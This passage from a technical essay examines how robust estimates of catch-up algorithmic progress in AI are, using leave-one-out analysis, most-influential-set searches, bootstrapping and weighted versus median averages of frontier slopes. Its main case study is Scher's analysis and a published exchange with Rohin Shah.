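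The shortcut formulas fail on an efficiency frontier because they assume that the other points in the fit stay the same. Stanford's *Diagnostics II*, from a statistics course, notes that Cook's distance can be calculated without refitting the regression for each deletion. That is correct for an ordinary regression, including a fit to all AI models. But removing a model from an efficiency frontier can bring other models onto it, and the formula doesn't account for them.

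A similar problem arises in regressions where the data also determine which variables to include. Léger and Altman (1993), in *Assessing influence in variable selection problems*, distinguish between measuring a case's influence with the chosen variables held fixed and choosing the variables again after each deletion. The first method misses any effect the case had on which variables were chosen. Rebuilding the frontier is like the second method, except that it selects AI models rather than variables.

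Software can make this mistake easy. Stata, a statistics package, has a "jackknife" command that repeats an estimate with one observation left out at a time, which gives DFBETA for many kinds of estimate. If the analyst builds the frontier first and then runs such a command on the frontier models, the hidden model cannot enter the frontier. The code that builds the frontier has to run again each time a model is left out.

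Replacements matter most at the ends of a line. When a model in the middle is removed, its replacement must have come out before the next record and used an amount of compute between that of the removed model and that of the previous record, so it is usually close to the model it replaces. But a replacement for the first model can have used any amount of compute, and a replacement for the last can have come out much later.

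For example, suppose the data also include a model from year 2 with a log compute of 24.1. It isn't on the frontier because the year 1 model used less compute. If we remove the year 1 model and rebuild the frontier, the year 2 model joins it, and the slope is 0.58, or 3.8× a year, instead of the 57× in the first table. The estimate is lower because the year 2 model extends the line over a second year in which compute requirements barely fell.

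### Scher's leave-one-out results

Scher applied the full procedure, with rebuilding, to the data behind his main results. The table shows the slopes, the corresponding yearly rates, and the weights in his weighted mean.

| Threshold | Models on the line | Baseline slope | Lowest slope | Highest slope | Largest change | Yearly rates | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 1.35 | −0.24 | 9×–22× | 5 |
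| 10 | 3 | 1.85 | 0.06 | 7.01 | +5.16 | 1.2×–10 million× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 1.10 | −0.14 | 8×–13× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.52 | +0.58 | 8×–33× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 2.32 | 1.70 | 2.50 | −0.62 | 50×–320× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.41 | +0.19 | 14×–26× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 3.98 | +2.56 | 21×–9,500× | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 1.22 | 0.93 | 4.22 | +3.01 | 9×–17,000× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 4.48 | 3.52 | 5.32 | −0.96 | 3,300×–210,000× | 8 |
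| 50 | 2 | 0.32 | Not tested | Not tested | | | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 1.05 | Not tested | Not tested | | | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 0.75 | Not tested | Not tested | | | 0 |
| 65 | 1 | No line | | | | | 0 |

(The baseline at a threshold of 20 is 0.94 here and 0.93 in his main results, a difference too small to matter.)

Lines fitted to only two models can't be tested this way. Removing either model leaves one point, which a line of any slope would fit. If another model replaces the one removed, the new line compares a different pair. The formulas also fail, because they divide by 1 − h and both models have a leverage (h) of exactly 1. The three lines with only two models still make up a quarter of the slopes in Scher's median.

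Using three models is barely better. At a threshold of 10, the lowest leave-one-out slope is 0.06, which matches the slope from Scher's run with only Confident estimates. That run left out GPT-4, so removing GPT-4 is almost certainly what lowers the rate from 70× to 1.2×.

The highest slope at this threshold, 7.01, is consistent with removing the last model. That would leave only GPT-4 and a model from July 2023 that used about 250 times less compute. Such a drop over four months works out to 10 million× a year. The threshold-10 line therefore gives almost no information about a yearly rate, even though its baseline of 70× looks plausible next to the others.

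The same problem affects Ho and colleagues' capability bands. A band needs only three record-setting models, so leaving one out could leave just two points to fit a line through. Ho and colleagues' direct estimates range from 2× to 400× a year, and they consider the method quite unreliable.

### Are outliers behind the fast rates?

Scher concludes that outlier models are not a main cause of the rapid progress he finds. He argues that if outliers often inflated the slopes, the lowest leave-one-out slopes would be far below the baselines. He describes the ranges as moderate and notes that the lowest slopes are often still high.

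The results support a narrow version of this conclusion. At eight of the nine testable thresholds, removing any single model leaves the rate at about 8× a year or higher, well above the older estimate of 3×. At five of the nine, the removal with the largest effect makes progress look faster, so the largest changes do not mostly suggest that the slopes were inflated.

Removing any one model would also leave the combined estimates above 3×. If every weighted line fell to its lowest slope at the same time, Scher's weighted mean would fall from 1.76 to 1.34, or from 57× to 22× a year. No single removal could lower it that far, because the lines generally reach their minimums when different models are removed. A similar calculation for the median gives at least 8×, however low the three untested slopes fell.

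Leave-one-out results also settled a dispute about two models. A critic had argued that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 were driving Scher's results. Scher replied that Llama 3.1-405B is on only one line, for a threshold of 25, and isn't the most influential model there. Grok 3 has more influence, but the slope at a threshold of 45 is still about 3.5 without it. The critic accepted that the claim was wrong.

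However, the ranges are wider than "moderate" suggests. At thresholds of 10, 35, 40 and 45, the highest leave-one-out rate is at least 60 times the lowest. At 35 and 40, the rate could have been far higher without one model. Both lines start on 20 January 2025, presumably with DeepSeek-R1, which came out that day. Grok 3 followed four weeks later with much more compute, so it isn't on either line. If R1 were missing, Grok 3 would probably become the first model on both. The resulting slopes of 3.98 and 4.22 are close to the 4.48 at a threshold of 45, where Grok 3 does come first.

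This looks like a real case of the hidden model in the invented example. If removing R1 explains both jumps and doesn't change the other lines, it would raise Scher's weighted mean from 1.76 to 2.41, or from 57× to about 260× a year. Removing Grok 3 would only lower it to 1.64, or 44×. The median would stay at 16× either way. So R1 may have the most influence on the weighted mean, even though it doesn't look like an outlier.

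Scher tests for inflated slopes using the low end of each range, so his test isn't designed to detect this. His data are good evidence that catch-up progress was faster than 3× a year, whichever single model is left out, but they don't show that the 57× figure is stable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an 80% interval of 2× to 200×, which reflects the evidence better than the 60× in the title.

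### What a narrow range can miss

A narrow leave-one-out range is good evidence that no single model determines the slope, but it can't rule out an error that affects many models in the same way.

For example, Scher's compute figures mostly cover only pre-training. He believes post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of these models, with exceptions such as Grok 4, so the omission probably has little effect on his results. But suppose the missing share grew steadily, until after a year the recorded figures were half the true ones. Every slope, including each leave-one-out slope, would then be 0.30 too high, which doubles the yearly rate but leaves the range of slopes as narrow as before.

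The line for a threshold of 45 passes the test, but its result is still unbelievable. Its lowest leave-one-out rate is 3,300× a year, so no single model is responsible for such a fast rate. Even without Grok 3, the line is too short to give a reliable yearly rate.

Leave-one-out analysis can't show whether a straight line is the right equation either. In the invented example, compute falls by 0.9 powers of ten in the first quarter and by only 0.2 to 0.3 in each later quarter. The first developer may have wasted compute, or progress may have slowed after a fast start. If progress slowed, the first model is a valid data point and the straight line is the wrong equation. The change in slope when the first model is left out doesn't show which explanation is true.

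The leave-one-out range is also not a confidence interval. For the five invented models, the range is 9× to 57× a year, while the 95% confidence interval for the slope is about 3× to 280×. Even that interval is based on the assumption that the frontier models are a random sample around a straight line, which they are not. Adding more models usually narrows the leave-one-out range because each has less leverage, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share.

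Other reasonable analyses can fall outside the leave-one-out range. At a threshold of 15, Scher's leave-one-out slopes cover only 0.90 to 1.10, the narrowest range in the table. Restricting the data to Confident compute estimates gives a slope of 1.52, or 33× a year instead of 11×. This filter's slopes fall outside the leave-one-out range at five of the nine thresholds. Changing an inclusion rule can remove several models at once, and removing them one at a time doesn't predict the combined effect. If two models are similar, for example, removing either one may hardly move the line, even though removing both would.

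### What to do with an influential model

The analyst should first check the compute estimate and capability score of the influential model and of any model that replaces it on the frontier.

The ordinary residual understates how large an error would have to be to explain the result, because an influential point pulls the fitted line towards itself. The deleted residual avoids this by comparing the model with a line fitted to the others. It equals eᵢ / (1 − hᵢ), where eᵢ is the ordinary residual and hᵢ is the model's leverage, provided that leaving the model out doesn't bring another into the sample.

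For the first invented model, the ordinary residual is 0.26, so the model used 1.8 times the compute on the fitted line. The deleted residual is 0.65, so it used about 4.5 times the compute predicted by a line fitted to the other four. If Epoch AI had graded its compute estimate for the model as Likely, which allows for an error of up to a factor of 10, an error in that estimate could easily explain the gap. If the grade were Confident, such an error would be a less convincing explanation, and a wasteful training run or a real change in the rate would be more plausible.

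If the check finds an error, the analyst should correct it. Penn State's course also allows deleting a point that isn't part of the population under study. But if the analyst removes an influential model because, for instance, it is distilled, they must also remove every other distilled model, including those with no influence on the slope.

A valid model should stay in the main estimate. Penn State and Chen advise against deleting points merely because they don't fit. Grok 3 is a real model, and its training compute is part of the history Scher set out to measure. An analyst who thinks wasteful first models distort the rate should adopt a general rule for choosing where lines start and apply it at every threshold.

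Deleting influential models also makes the estimate look more certain than it is. In the invented example, the line fits almost perfectly without the first model, with an R² of 0.99, and the 95% interval shrinks from about 3×–280× to 5×–16×. A reader who saw only the second interval would think the data gave a precise rate, when the interval is narrow mainly because one model was deleted.

If the data are correct but the doubt remains, it is best to publish both fits. *Relic* (2026), a paper about AI agents that work together, has a good format for this. It compares two set-ups across ten workloads, then repeats the comparison leaving out each workload in turn. For one measure, the difference across all ten workloads is 6.51 percentage points, and the leave-one-out results range from 5.39 (without the fourth workload) to 7.98 (without the first). The table also gives the number of refits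 whose confidence intervals are entirely above zero. For another measure, all ten estimates are positive, but only eight of the intervals are entirely above zero.

Scher's table gives the lowest and highest slopes but doesn't name the models whose removal produced them. Adding the names would let readers check those models' compute estimates for themselves. For a frontier line, the analyst should also name any model that joins the frontier when another is left out. An entry for the invented data, including the hidden model from year 0.05, would be "1.48 with all models; 1.60 without the model from year 0, which the model from year 0.05 replaces".

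## Removing groups of models and resampling

Leave-one-out analysis removes one model at a time. If two unusual models pull a fitted line in the same direction, removing either one may change the line very little because the other still pulls it that way, an effect statisticians call masking.

The five invented models from the previous section and the hidden model from year 0.05 include such a pair. The hidden model joins the frontier only when the model from year 0 is removed. The table gives the log slope and yearly rate for a line through the frontier models and for a line through all six models.

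| Models removed | Frontier models only | All models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.48 (30×) | 1.69 (48×) |
| Year 0 | 1.60 (39×) | 1.60 (39×) |
| Year 0.05 | 1.48 (30×) | 1.48 (30×) |
| Both | 0.96 (9×) | 0.96 (9×) |

Removing any single model leaves the frontier rate at 29× a year or higher, but removing both early models cuts it to 9×. For the line through all six models, removing the early models one at a time lowers the log slope by 0.09 and 0.21, while removing both lowers it by 0.73, so adding up the leave-one-out results would miss more than half of the joint effect.

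Two early models with high compute estimates may show how much compute it really took to reach the threshold. If different developers trained them and the estimates come from separate sources, they are better evidence of this than one model would be. If one developer trained both, or the same mistake affected both estimates, they should count as little more than one model.

### Removing a model from every line, then its relatives

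A model that reaches one threshold also reaches every lower one, so GPT-4 is the first model on Scher's lines for the thresholds 5, 10, 15 and 20. His twelve lines have only six different start dates and six different end dates.

Scher didn't publish combined rates with a model removed from every line at once, but his leave-one-out ranges limit how much removing GPT-4 could change them. At a threshold of 10, the slope without GPT-4 is almost certainly 0.06. At the other three thresholds, it must lie within the published range. The weighted mean would therefore fall from 57× a year to between 38× and 53×, and the median would go from 16× to between 10× and 17×.

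The next step is to remove whole families of models, including all the models built on the same base model. Removing a single model based on Llama-3-8B from Zhang and colleagues' leaderboard data tests almost nothing, because hundreds of others have the same compute figure.

After model families, the next groups to remove are developers, because a company's models can share things like its spending habits and how much it discloses, even when their recipes differ. Excluding DeepSeek from Scher's data would probably remove the first model at thresholds of 35 and 40 (R1). It would also remove the last model at 60 and the only frontier model at 65 (both DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp). Deleting one model at a time would not show how much the results depend on that one company.

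Removing a larger group tends to shift the estimate more, so the analyst needs a baseline for comparison. If removing a developer's twelve models shifts the log slope by 0.4, the analyst can remove twelve models at random, rebuild the frontiers, and repeat this many times from the full set. The shift of 0.4 is notable only if random removals rarely cause one that large.

### The dispute over Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3

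Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, is the critic of Scher's method mentioned in earlier sections. In a comment on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, he argued that the fast rates came mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, along with Grok 4 in the version that includes it. He expected that without these models, the method would give results similar to those of earlier work.

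Scher reran the analysis without Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The weighted mean log slope fell from 1.76 to 1.64, which lowers the rate from 57× to 44× a year. The median stayed at 1.21, or 16×.

Shah withdrew his claim but still considered the change in the mean "pretty significant" for the loss of two data points. He assumed that Grok 3 alone was responsible, and it does account for nearly all of the change in the leave-one-out results. He preferred the median because it is more robust to such outliers.

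However, Scher's rerun only covers the pair that Shah named, and removing GPT-4 and Grok 3 would have a larger effect. These two models are on different lines, so their effects on the weighted mean add up. Without them, the rate would fall to between 30× and 40×. That is still far above the older estimate of 3×, so Scher's main conclusion holds here too.

Shah and Scher continued to disagree about how much the spread of the results matters. Shah pointed out that Scher's tables contain rates as low as 1.2× and as high as 19,400× a year, or 26 quadrillion× with Grok 4. His main objection to the method was this spread and the results' sensitivity to choices that shouldn't matter much, rather than the small number of models.

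Scher replied that the spread shows only that nobody should be confident in a particular number, and he wasn't confident in one. He added that most of the low results were still higher than the 3× he had previously believed.

Shah agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up progress. He thought a yearly fall of 16× to 26× in the cost of reaching a benchmark score was reasonable, or perhaps slightly high. But he thought real catch-up was slower, because later models are more likely to have been trained towards the benchmarks and to use reasoning.

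Shah has the stronger case on the 57× figure. Removing GPT-4 and Grok 3 could lower it to 30×, and removing R1 alone could raise it to about 260×. An estimate that changes this much when one or two of 80 models are removed can support at most a claim about the order of magnitude.

### Searching for the most damaging set

An analyst can search for the smallest set of models whose removal would overturn a conclusion, rather than guess which models to remove. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) developed a fast way to do this for large data sets. They define the "Most Influential Set" as the points whose removal changes the result most, given a limit on the share of the data that can be dropped. They also consider the smallest share whose removal would change the result by a given amount.

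One of their examples is a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on household business profit was a loss of $4.55 every two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of $5.88. Without one particular household, the estimate became a gain of $0.40. Without 15 households, it became a gain of $7.03 with a standard error of $2.55, which is statistically significant.

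Testing every possible set quickly becomes impossible. At one second per fit, trying every set of four from 400 data points would take over 33 years. Broderick and colleagues instead give each point a weight of 1 and calculate how fast the result changes as that weight falls slightly. They treat this rate of change as constant all the way down to zero, add up the effects and pick the points with the largest total. For a straight line, the approximate change in the log slope from removing model i is

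(tᵢ − t̄) · eᵢ / Σ(tⱼ − t̄)²

This is the DFBETA formula with the sign reversed and without the division by 1 − hᵢ, so it understates the effect of any model with high leverage.

For the line through all six invented models, the formula correctly picks the two early models as the pair that lowers the slope most. But it predicts a slope of 1.50 without them, or 31× a year, while the true slope is 0.96, or 9×. Broderick and colleagues recommend refitting without the chosen points, which gives the exact effect of removing that set. The worst possible set of the same size must have at least as large an effect. A refit can therefore prove that a result is fragile but not that it is robust, because the approximation may have missed a set with a larger effect.

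Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, found such failures in simple regressions. In one example, 1,000 points follow a falling line, but one extremely distant point makes the overall slope positive. The approximation selected an ordinary point to drop, because the distant point had pulled the fitted line so close to itself that it had almost no residual.

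In another simulation, ten distant points out of 1,010 changed the slope from −0.99 to 0.52. The approximation identified a mixture of ordinary and distant points for removal, and the slope was still positive when the model was refitted without them. Summing the exact effects of removing each point alone also failed, because the distant points masked one another's influence. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) examines how methods that rank points by their individual influence can go wrong in linear regression.

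The method that passed all of Huang and colleagues' tests removes the most influential point, refits, and repeats with the remaining points. Such a method is called greedy because it takes the best option at each step and never reverses an earlier choice.

The greedy search works on the line through all six invented models, where it lowers the slope by removing the model from year 0.05 and then the one from year 0. It fails on the frontier line because removing the model from year 0 adds the hidden model to the frontier and raises the rate. The search removes the models from years 0.75 and 0.5 instead and stops at 28× a year, missing the pair whose removal gives 9×.

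Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, show that greedy search can fail in ordinary regression too. In their example with five points, the most influential single point isn't one of the three whose joint removal changes the slope most. They therefore developed an exact method, based on writing the change in the log slope as

W / G

where W is the sum of (tᵢ − t̄) · eᵢ over the removed points, and G is the sum of (tᵢ − t̄)² over the points that remain. The method starts with a guess for this ratio and scores each point by (tᵢ − t̄) · eᵢ plus the guess times (tᵢ − t̄)². It removes the points with the highest scores, updates the ratio and repeats until the set stops changing. To search for the largest decrease instead, the analyst reverses the sign of every residual.

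The method matched a full search in every simulation small enough to check. With a million observations, it found the most influential 100,000 in less than 200 milliseconds.

But the guarantee depends on holding t̄ and the residuals at their values for the full data. A refit also changes the average date and the height of the line. These changes hardly matter when removing ten points out of 10,000, but they matter a lot on a short line. For the two early invented models, W/G gives a slope of 1.37, or 23× a year, compared with 0.96 from a refit.

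Like Cook's distance, these formulas don't account for models that join an efficiency frontier after others are removed. But the data sets are small enough to test removals directly. Scher's 80 models form 3,160 pairs and 82,160 sets of three, and a computer can fit the few straight lines needed for each group very quickly.

The search can also skip most of these sets. A model off the frontier has no effect until a frontier model that keeps it off is removed. For a single line, the analyst can remove each frontier model, rebuild the frontier, and then remove each model on the new frontier. With about eight models on a line, testing pairs this way takes roughly 64 refits instead of 3,160. Testing only pairs from the original frontier would miss the hidden model in the invented data.

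Konrad and Kuschnig recommend reporting the largest increase and the largest decrease in the estimate for each number of points removed. In the invented data, the estimated frontier rate ranges from 29× to 57× a year when one model is removed, and from 9× to about 160× when two are removed. The analyst should also choose which conclusion to test before searching for models to remove. In this example, "faster than 3× a year" (a log slope above 0.48) holds whichever two models are removed, but removing one pair overturns "at least 10× a year."

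A result that fails such a test may still be correct. Two models are a third of the invented data, and removing the most influential third of a dataset would change almost any estimate. Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to keep fragile results but be more careful about applying them to other populations. Their fast approximation is most useful for fits to hundreds or thousands of models, where a full search would be too slow.

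### Bootstrapping by model and by family

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new data sets from the original one. Each has as many models as the original, but the draws are with replacement, so some models appear several times and others not at all. The analyst calculates the rate of progress for each new data set and usually reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

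For threshold lines, the analyst should resample the full list of models and rebuild all the lines from each resample. If a resample leaves out GPT-4, all four of its lines are then rebuilt without it. Resampling Scher's twelve slopes instead would treat them as independent and usually make the combined rate look too certain.

A bootstrap by model still treats each model as separate evidence. To bootstrap by family, the analyst draws whole families with replacement, counting an unrelated model as a family of one. The interval is usually wider because errors shared by related models no longer average out. The analyst can resample developers in the same way.

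Both versions estimate the uncertainty of minima poorly, and an efficiency frontier consists of minima. Suppose an analyst resamples 15 models to estimate the uncertainty in their lowest compute figure. About 64% of resamples include the model with that figure and so give exactly the original minimum. The rest give a higher one, and none can give a lower one, although a different set of developers might well have trained a model with less compute. Adding data doesn't solve this, because even with a very large sample, about 63% of resamples repeat the original minimum.

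Duplicate models in a bootstrap sample don't change a frontier, since a second copy of a model can't beat the first. The bootstrap therefore amounts to deleting more than a third of the models at random and rebuilding the lines. The results tend to cluster by which important models are left.

In Scher's data, GPT-4 would be missing from about 37% of resamples, and the slope at a threshold of 10 would usually be far lower in those resamples than in the ones that include it. About 23% of resamples would contain Grok 3 but not R1, and this would probably raise many of the slopes at thresholds of 35 and 40 to around 4. A 95% interval would not show this pattern, so a histogram of the resampled slopes is more informative.

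Very small samples also cause problems for resampling. If an analyst resampled only the three frontier models at a threshold of 10, there would be 27 equally likely draws. Only six would contain all three models. Another 18 would contain just two, which a straight line can fit perfectly, and the other three would repeat a single model, which isn't enough to fit a line.

Bootstrapping by family doesn't help when there are few families. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the compute slope k is an average over three Llama families. One resample in 27, or 3.7%, consists entirely of the family with the lowest slope, and the same share consists entirely of the family with the highest. A 95% interval leaves out only 2.5% at each end, so it would run from the lowest family's slope to the highest's, or from 4× to 20× a year, and drawing more resamples could not make it wider.

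A partial remedy for minima is to draw resamples much smaller than the original data set. In theory, this works if the data set is large and the resamples are a tiny share of it. With the 15 models at Scher's threshold of 45, a resample of four or five models would often have only one or two on the frontier.

The bootstrap works better for regressions on all models, such as the 809 in Mertens and colleagues' study, if the analyst resamples families or developers and there are enough of them. For a frontier of six or seven models, a bootstrap interval is less useful than a list of the models or groups of models whose removal changes the rate most.

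## Choosing between the mean and the median

A threshold analysis gives a separate slope for each capability level, and the analyst has to combine them into one rate. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher combines twelve slopes in two ways, getting a weighted mean of 57× a year and a median of 16× a year. The title uses the higher figure, but Anson Ho lists the result as 16× in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho considers rates such as 30,000× a year obviously dubious and prefers the median trend.

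### Averages of Scher's slopes

The table compares four ways of averaging the twelve slopes. The last column leaves out the steepest line, for a threshold of 45.

| Average | Log slope | Factor per year | Without threshold 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the yearly factors | | 2,500× | 36× |
| Scher's weighted mean log slope | 1.76 | 57× | 25× |
| Plain mean log slope | 1.48 | 30× | 16× |
| Median log slope | 1.21 | 16× | 16× |

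Without that line, the weighted mean log slope falls to 1.39 and the plain mean to 1.21, while the median only falls to 1.20.

The mean of the yearly factors is 2,500×, and it depends almost entirely on the fastest line. Averaging the same slopes in either of two other units gives about 10× a year, and those averages depend heavily on the slowest line. Averaged over the twelve rates, a developer would need 9.9% of the original compute after a year, and the halving time would be 3.5 months.

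Log slopes are the best unit for a mean because they treat errors in both directions equally. If one line's yearly factor is ten times too high and another's is ten times too low, the errors cancel. The median hardly depends on the unit, since converting slopes into yearly factors or halving times doesn't change which lines are in the middle.

Scher's weighted mean is higher than the plain mean mostly because he gave no weight to the thresholds of 50, 55 and 60, which all have below-average slopes. The other nine thresholds have weights between 5 and 9. Weighting those nine equally would give a mean of 1.74, or 55×, so the differences between their weights have little effect. The median of the same nine slopes is 1.22, or 17×. Most of the gap between Scher's two headline rates therefore comes from using a mean instead of a median. The line for the threshold of 45 has 12% of the total weight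 but contributes 30% of the weighted mean.

### Averages of Ho and colleagues' estimates

Ho and colleagues made the same kind of direct estimate for ten bands of capability and reported the median. From the lowest band to the highest, the yearly factors are 5, 3, 400, 300, 10, 40, 20, 10, 2 and 2.

| Average | All ten bands | Without the 400× and 300× bands |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 79× | 11.5× |
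| Geometric mean | 15× | 6.8× |
| Median | 10× | 7.5× |

The geometric mean is the mean of the log slopes, converted back to a yearly factor. It falls by more than half without the two largest estimates, while the median falls by a quarter. (With an even number of estimates, the median is the average of the middle two. Averaging their logs would give 7.1× instead of 7.5×.)

The 400× and 300× estimates are worth testing together because they probably share several models. The 400× band covers scores from 1.2 to 1.5, and the 300× band covers 1.3 to 1.6.

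The other bands overlap too, and a set with no overlap can include at most four of the ten. One such set has estimates of 5×, 400×, 40× and 2×, with a median of 14×. Another has 3×, 10×, 40× and 2×, with a median of 5.5×. (Each median is the geometric mean of the middle two estimates.) The median of all ten is therefore less certain than it would be if the bands were independent.

Ho and colleagues' other direct method, which tracks the best score at a fixed level of compute, has the same skew. The median gain corresponds to algorithmic progress of about 11× a year, but the mean gain of 0.58 capability units corresponds to 32×.

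### When the median is less steady

The median, which Shah preferred, can be less stable than the mean. When Scher included every compute estimate, however uncertain, his median rose from 16× to 70× a year, while his weighted mean barely changed.

| Compute estimates included | Plain mean | Weighted mean | Median | Median of thresholds 5–45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and Likely | 30× | 57× | 16× | 17× |
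| All | 34,000× | 55× | 70× | 17× |
| Confident only | 20× | 47× | 13× | 19× |

Adding the uncertain estimates puts Grok 4 at the start of the lines for thresholds of 50, 55, 60 and 65. In the main data, the first three of these lines had slopes below the median and the fourth had only one model. With Grok 4, all four have slopes above 8. This raises the median from 1.21 to 1.85, which is the slope at a threshold of 10. That line depends too heavily on GPT-4 to be a good basis for a combined rate.

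The median is 1.85 because four lines moved to the upper half of the list, where the slopes are further apart. The exact size of their new slopes doesn't affect it, and it would still be 1.85 if each of them had been 2. In the main data, four of the slopes lie between 1.05 and 1.22, so a shift of one or two places changes the median little. Before relying on a median, an analyst should look at the slopes on either side of it.

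Grok 4 doesn't affect Scher's weighted mean because the four lines it starts have zero weight. However, the weighted mean's stability across the three runs is partly misleading, because the line for 45 has a slope above 4.2 in every run and so raises every result. Without that line, the three weighted means would be 25×, 24× and 21×.

The last column combines the median with Scher's decision to ignore the highest thresholds. It gives the steadiest rates, between 17× and 19×. This supports excluding very short lines and then taking the median, as long as the analyst sets the exclusion rule before seeing the slopes.

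### Choosing the weights

Scher gave more weight to thresholds with many frontier models, since a single outlier has less effect on those lines. He gave less weight to the lowest thresholds because the data lack weak early models, but noted that the weights for these thresholds make little difference to the results.

These are sensible reasons, but the weights don't follow them consistently. The weights stay the same in all three runs, even though the lines change. With only Confident estimates, the line for 45 has three models instead of six and keeps its weight of 8. The line for 10 has two models and keeps its weight of 5, although lines with two models get no weight in the main data. With all estimates, the lines for 50 and above have three models each, as many as the line for 10, but still have zero weight. Their duration of less than three months would justify this, but the line for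 45 covers less than seven months and gets almost the highest weight.

A simple fixed rule would weight each line by its number of frontier models. This gives a mean log slope of 1.62, or 42× a year, for the main data. It still gives the line for 45 too much influence, because it ignores how short that line is.

Precision weights account for both the number of models and their dates. Each line gets a weight of

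wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

where SEᵢ is the standard error of its slope. If all the compute estimates are equally uncertain, this weight is proportional to the sum of squared distances between the models' release dates and their average date. Scher published the first and last dates and the number of models for each line, so one can calculate rough weights by assuming that releases were evenly spaced.

The line for 45 then gets 1.4% of the total weight, and the mean log slope is 1.21, or 16× a year. That matches Scher's median but isn't strong confirmation of it, because the four lines that start with GPT-4 get 88% of the weight. The result therefore mainly describes progress at low capability levels and depends on GPT-4's compute estimate.

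Precision weights also assume that every line has the same true slope. To check this, the analyst can calculate

Q = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / SEᵢ²

where sᵢ is each line's slope and s̄ is their precision-weighted mean. If twelve independent lines had the same true slope, Q would average 11. With compute errors typical of Epoch AI's "Likely" grade, Q is also 11, so errors alone could explain why Scher's slopes differ so much. With errors typical of the "Confident" grade, Q is about 45, which suggests that the true slopes differ.

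If the true slopes differ, the weights should be 1 / (SEᵢ² + τ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true slopes. This makes the weights more equal. With Confident-grade errors, a standard formula based on Q gives a τ of about 0.5, and the mean log slope rises to 1.56, or 36×. The weighted result is 16× or 36×, depending on how accurate the compute estimates are. Scher's data mix both grades. Q is also only a rough guide, because the lines share models.

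### How much bad data an average can take

An estimator's breakdown point is the largest share of the data that can be bad without making the estimate arbitrarily wrong. For a mean it is zero, because one sufficiently extreme slope can move the mean to any value. A trimmed mean removes the same number of slopes from each end of the sorted list and averages the rest. The median of twelve slopes is a trimmed mean that removes five from each end.

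| Average of the twelve slopes | Log slope | Factor per year | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.48 | 30× | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, one removed from each end | 1.30 | 20× | 1 in 12 (8%) |
| Trimmed mean, two removed from each end | 1.24 | 17× | 2 in 12 (17%) |
| Median | 1.21 | 16× | 5 in 12 (42%) |

As the number of slopes grows, the median's breakdown point approaches 50%, the highest possible for a reasonable average. A trimmed mean uses more of the data and usually varies less when there are no outliers, but the analyst has to guess how many slopes might be bad. In Scher's run with all compute estimates, four of the thirteen slopes are absurd. A trimmed mean that removes two slopes from each end would give about 2,900× a year, compared with 70× for the median.

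A rate of 70× is still more than four times the original median. A high breakdown point guarantees only that bad data can't push the result beyond the range of the good slopes, and that range is wide here.

A bigger problem with applying breakdown points to threshold lines is that one model can affect many slopes. The calculation above counts bad slopes, but errors usually occur in the data for individual models. Suppose a model released in September 2025 scores 50, and the database lists far too little training compute for it. The model qualifies for every threshold up to 50, so it would become the last point on ten of Scher's twelve lines. If its listed compute were low enough, those ten slopes would be far too steep, and so would the median of all twelve.

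Scher's median has a breakdown point of zero when the analyst counts models instead of slopes. The median protects against one outlying slope, but it can't replace checking the compute estimates of the lowest-compute models.

### Resistant line fits

An analyst can also reduce the effect of outliers when fitting each line. Ordinary least squares minimises the sum of squared residuals, so an AI model twice as far from the line adds four times as much to that sum. Three common alternatives give large residuals less influence.

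Least absolute deviations minimises the sum of the residuals' absolute sizes. Huber loss is a compromise between this and least squares. For a residual z and a chosen cutoff δ, it is

½z² if |z| ≤ δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) otherwise

so small residuals count by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size. The Theil–Sen estimator doesn't minimise residuals. It calculates the slope between every pair of models and takes the median.

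The five invented models from the leave-one-out example form ten pairs. The pairs' log slopes are 0.80, 0.80, 0.93, 1.00, 1.00, 1.20, 1.60, 1.87, 2.20 and 3.60. The four steepest all involve the first model, which used an unusually large amount of compute. The median slope is 1.10, or 13× a year, while least squares gives 1.48, or 30× a year.

The table also shows what happens if the first model came out a year earlier, at year −1, with a log compute of 27.5. That is about 40 times the compute that a line through the other four models would predict.

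| Method | Original five models | With the earlier first model |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.48 (30×) | 1.81 (65×) |
| Least absolute deviations | 1.00–1.20 (10×–16×) | 1.89 (77×) |
| Huber loss, δ = 0.1 | 1.20 (16×) | 1.88 (75×) |
| Theil–Sen | 1.10 (13×) | 1.10 (13×) |

In the second case, least absolute deviations gives a faster rate than least squares. The other four models were released close together, so tilting the line to pass through the early model adds only a little to each of their residuals. The total absolute residual is 0.89 for a line through the early model, but at least 1.4 for any line through two of the others.

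Least absolute deviations and Huber loss limit the effect of a model's residual but not of its leverage. They therefore protect much better against a bad compute estimate in the middle of a line than against one at either end, where an error has the largest effect. Huber loss also depends on δ. With δ = 0.3, none of the original five residuals is large enough to count as an outlier, so the result is the same as with least squares.

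Theil–Sen resists this kind of error because the early model appears in only four of the ten pairs, however far it is from the others. Its breakdown point is about 29% in large samples, but it can withstand one arbitrarily bad end point only if the line has at least five models. An end point is in half of the pairs when there are four models and in two thirds when there are three. Eight of Scher's twelve lines have five or more models.

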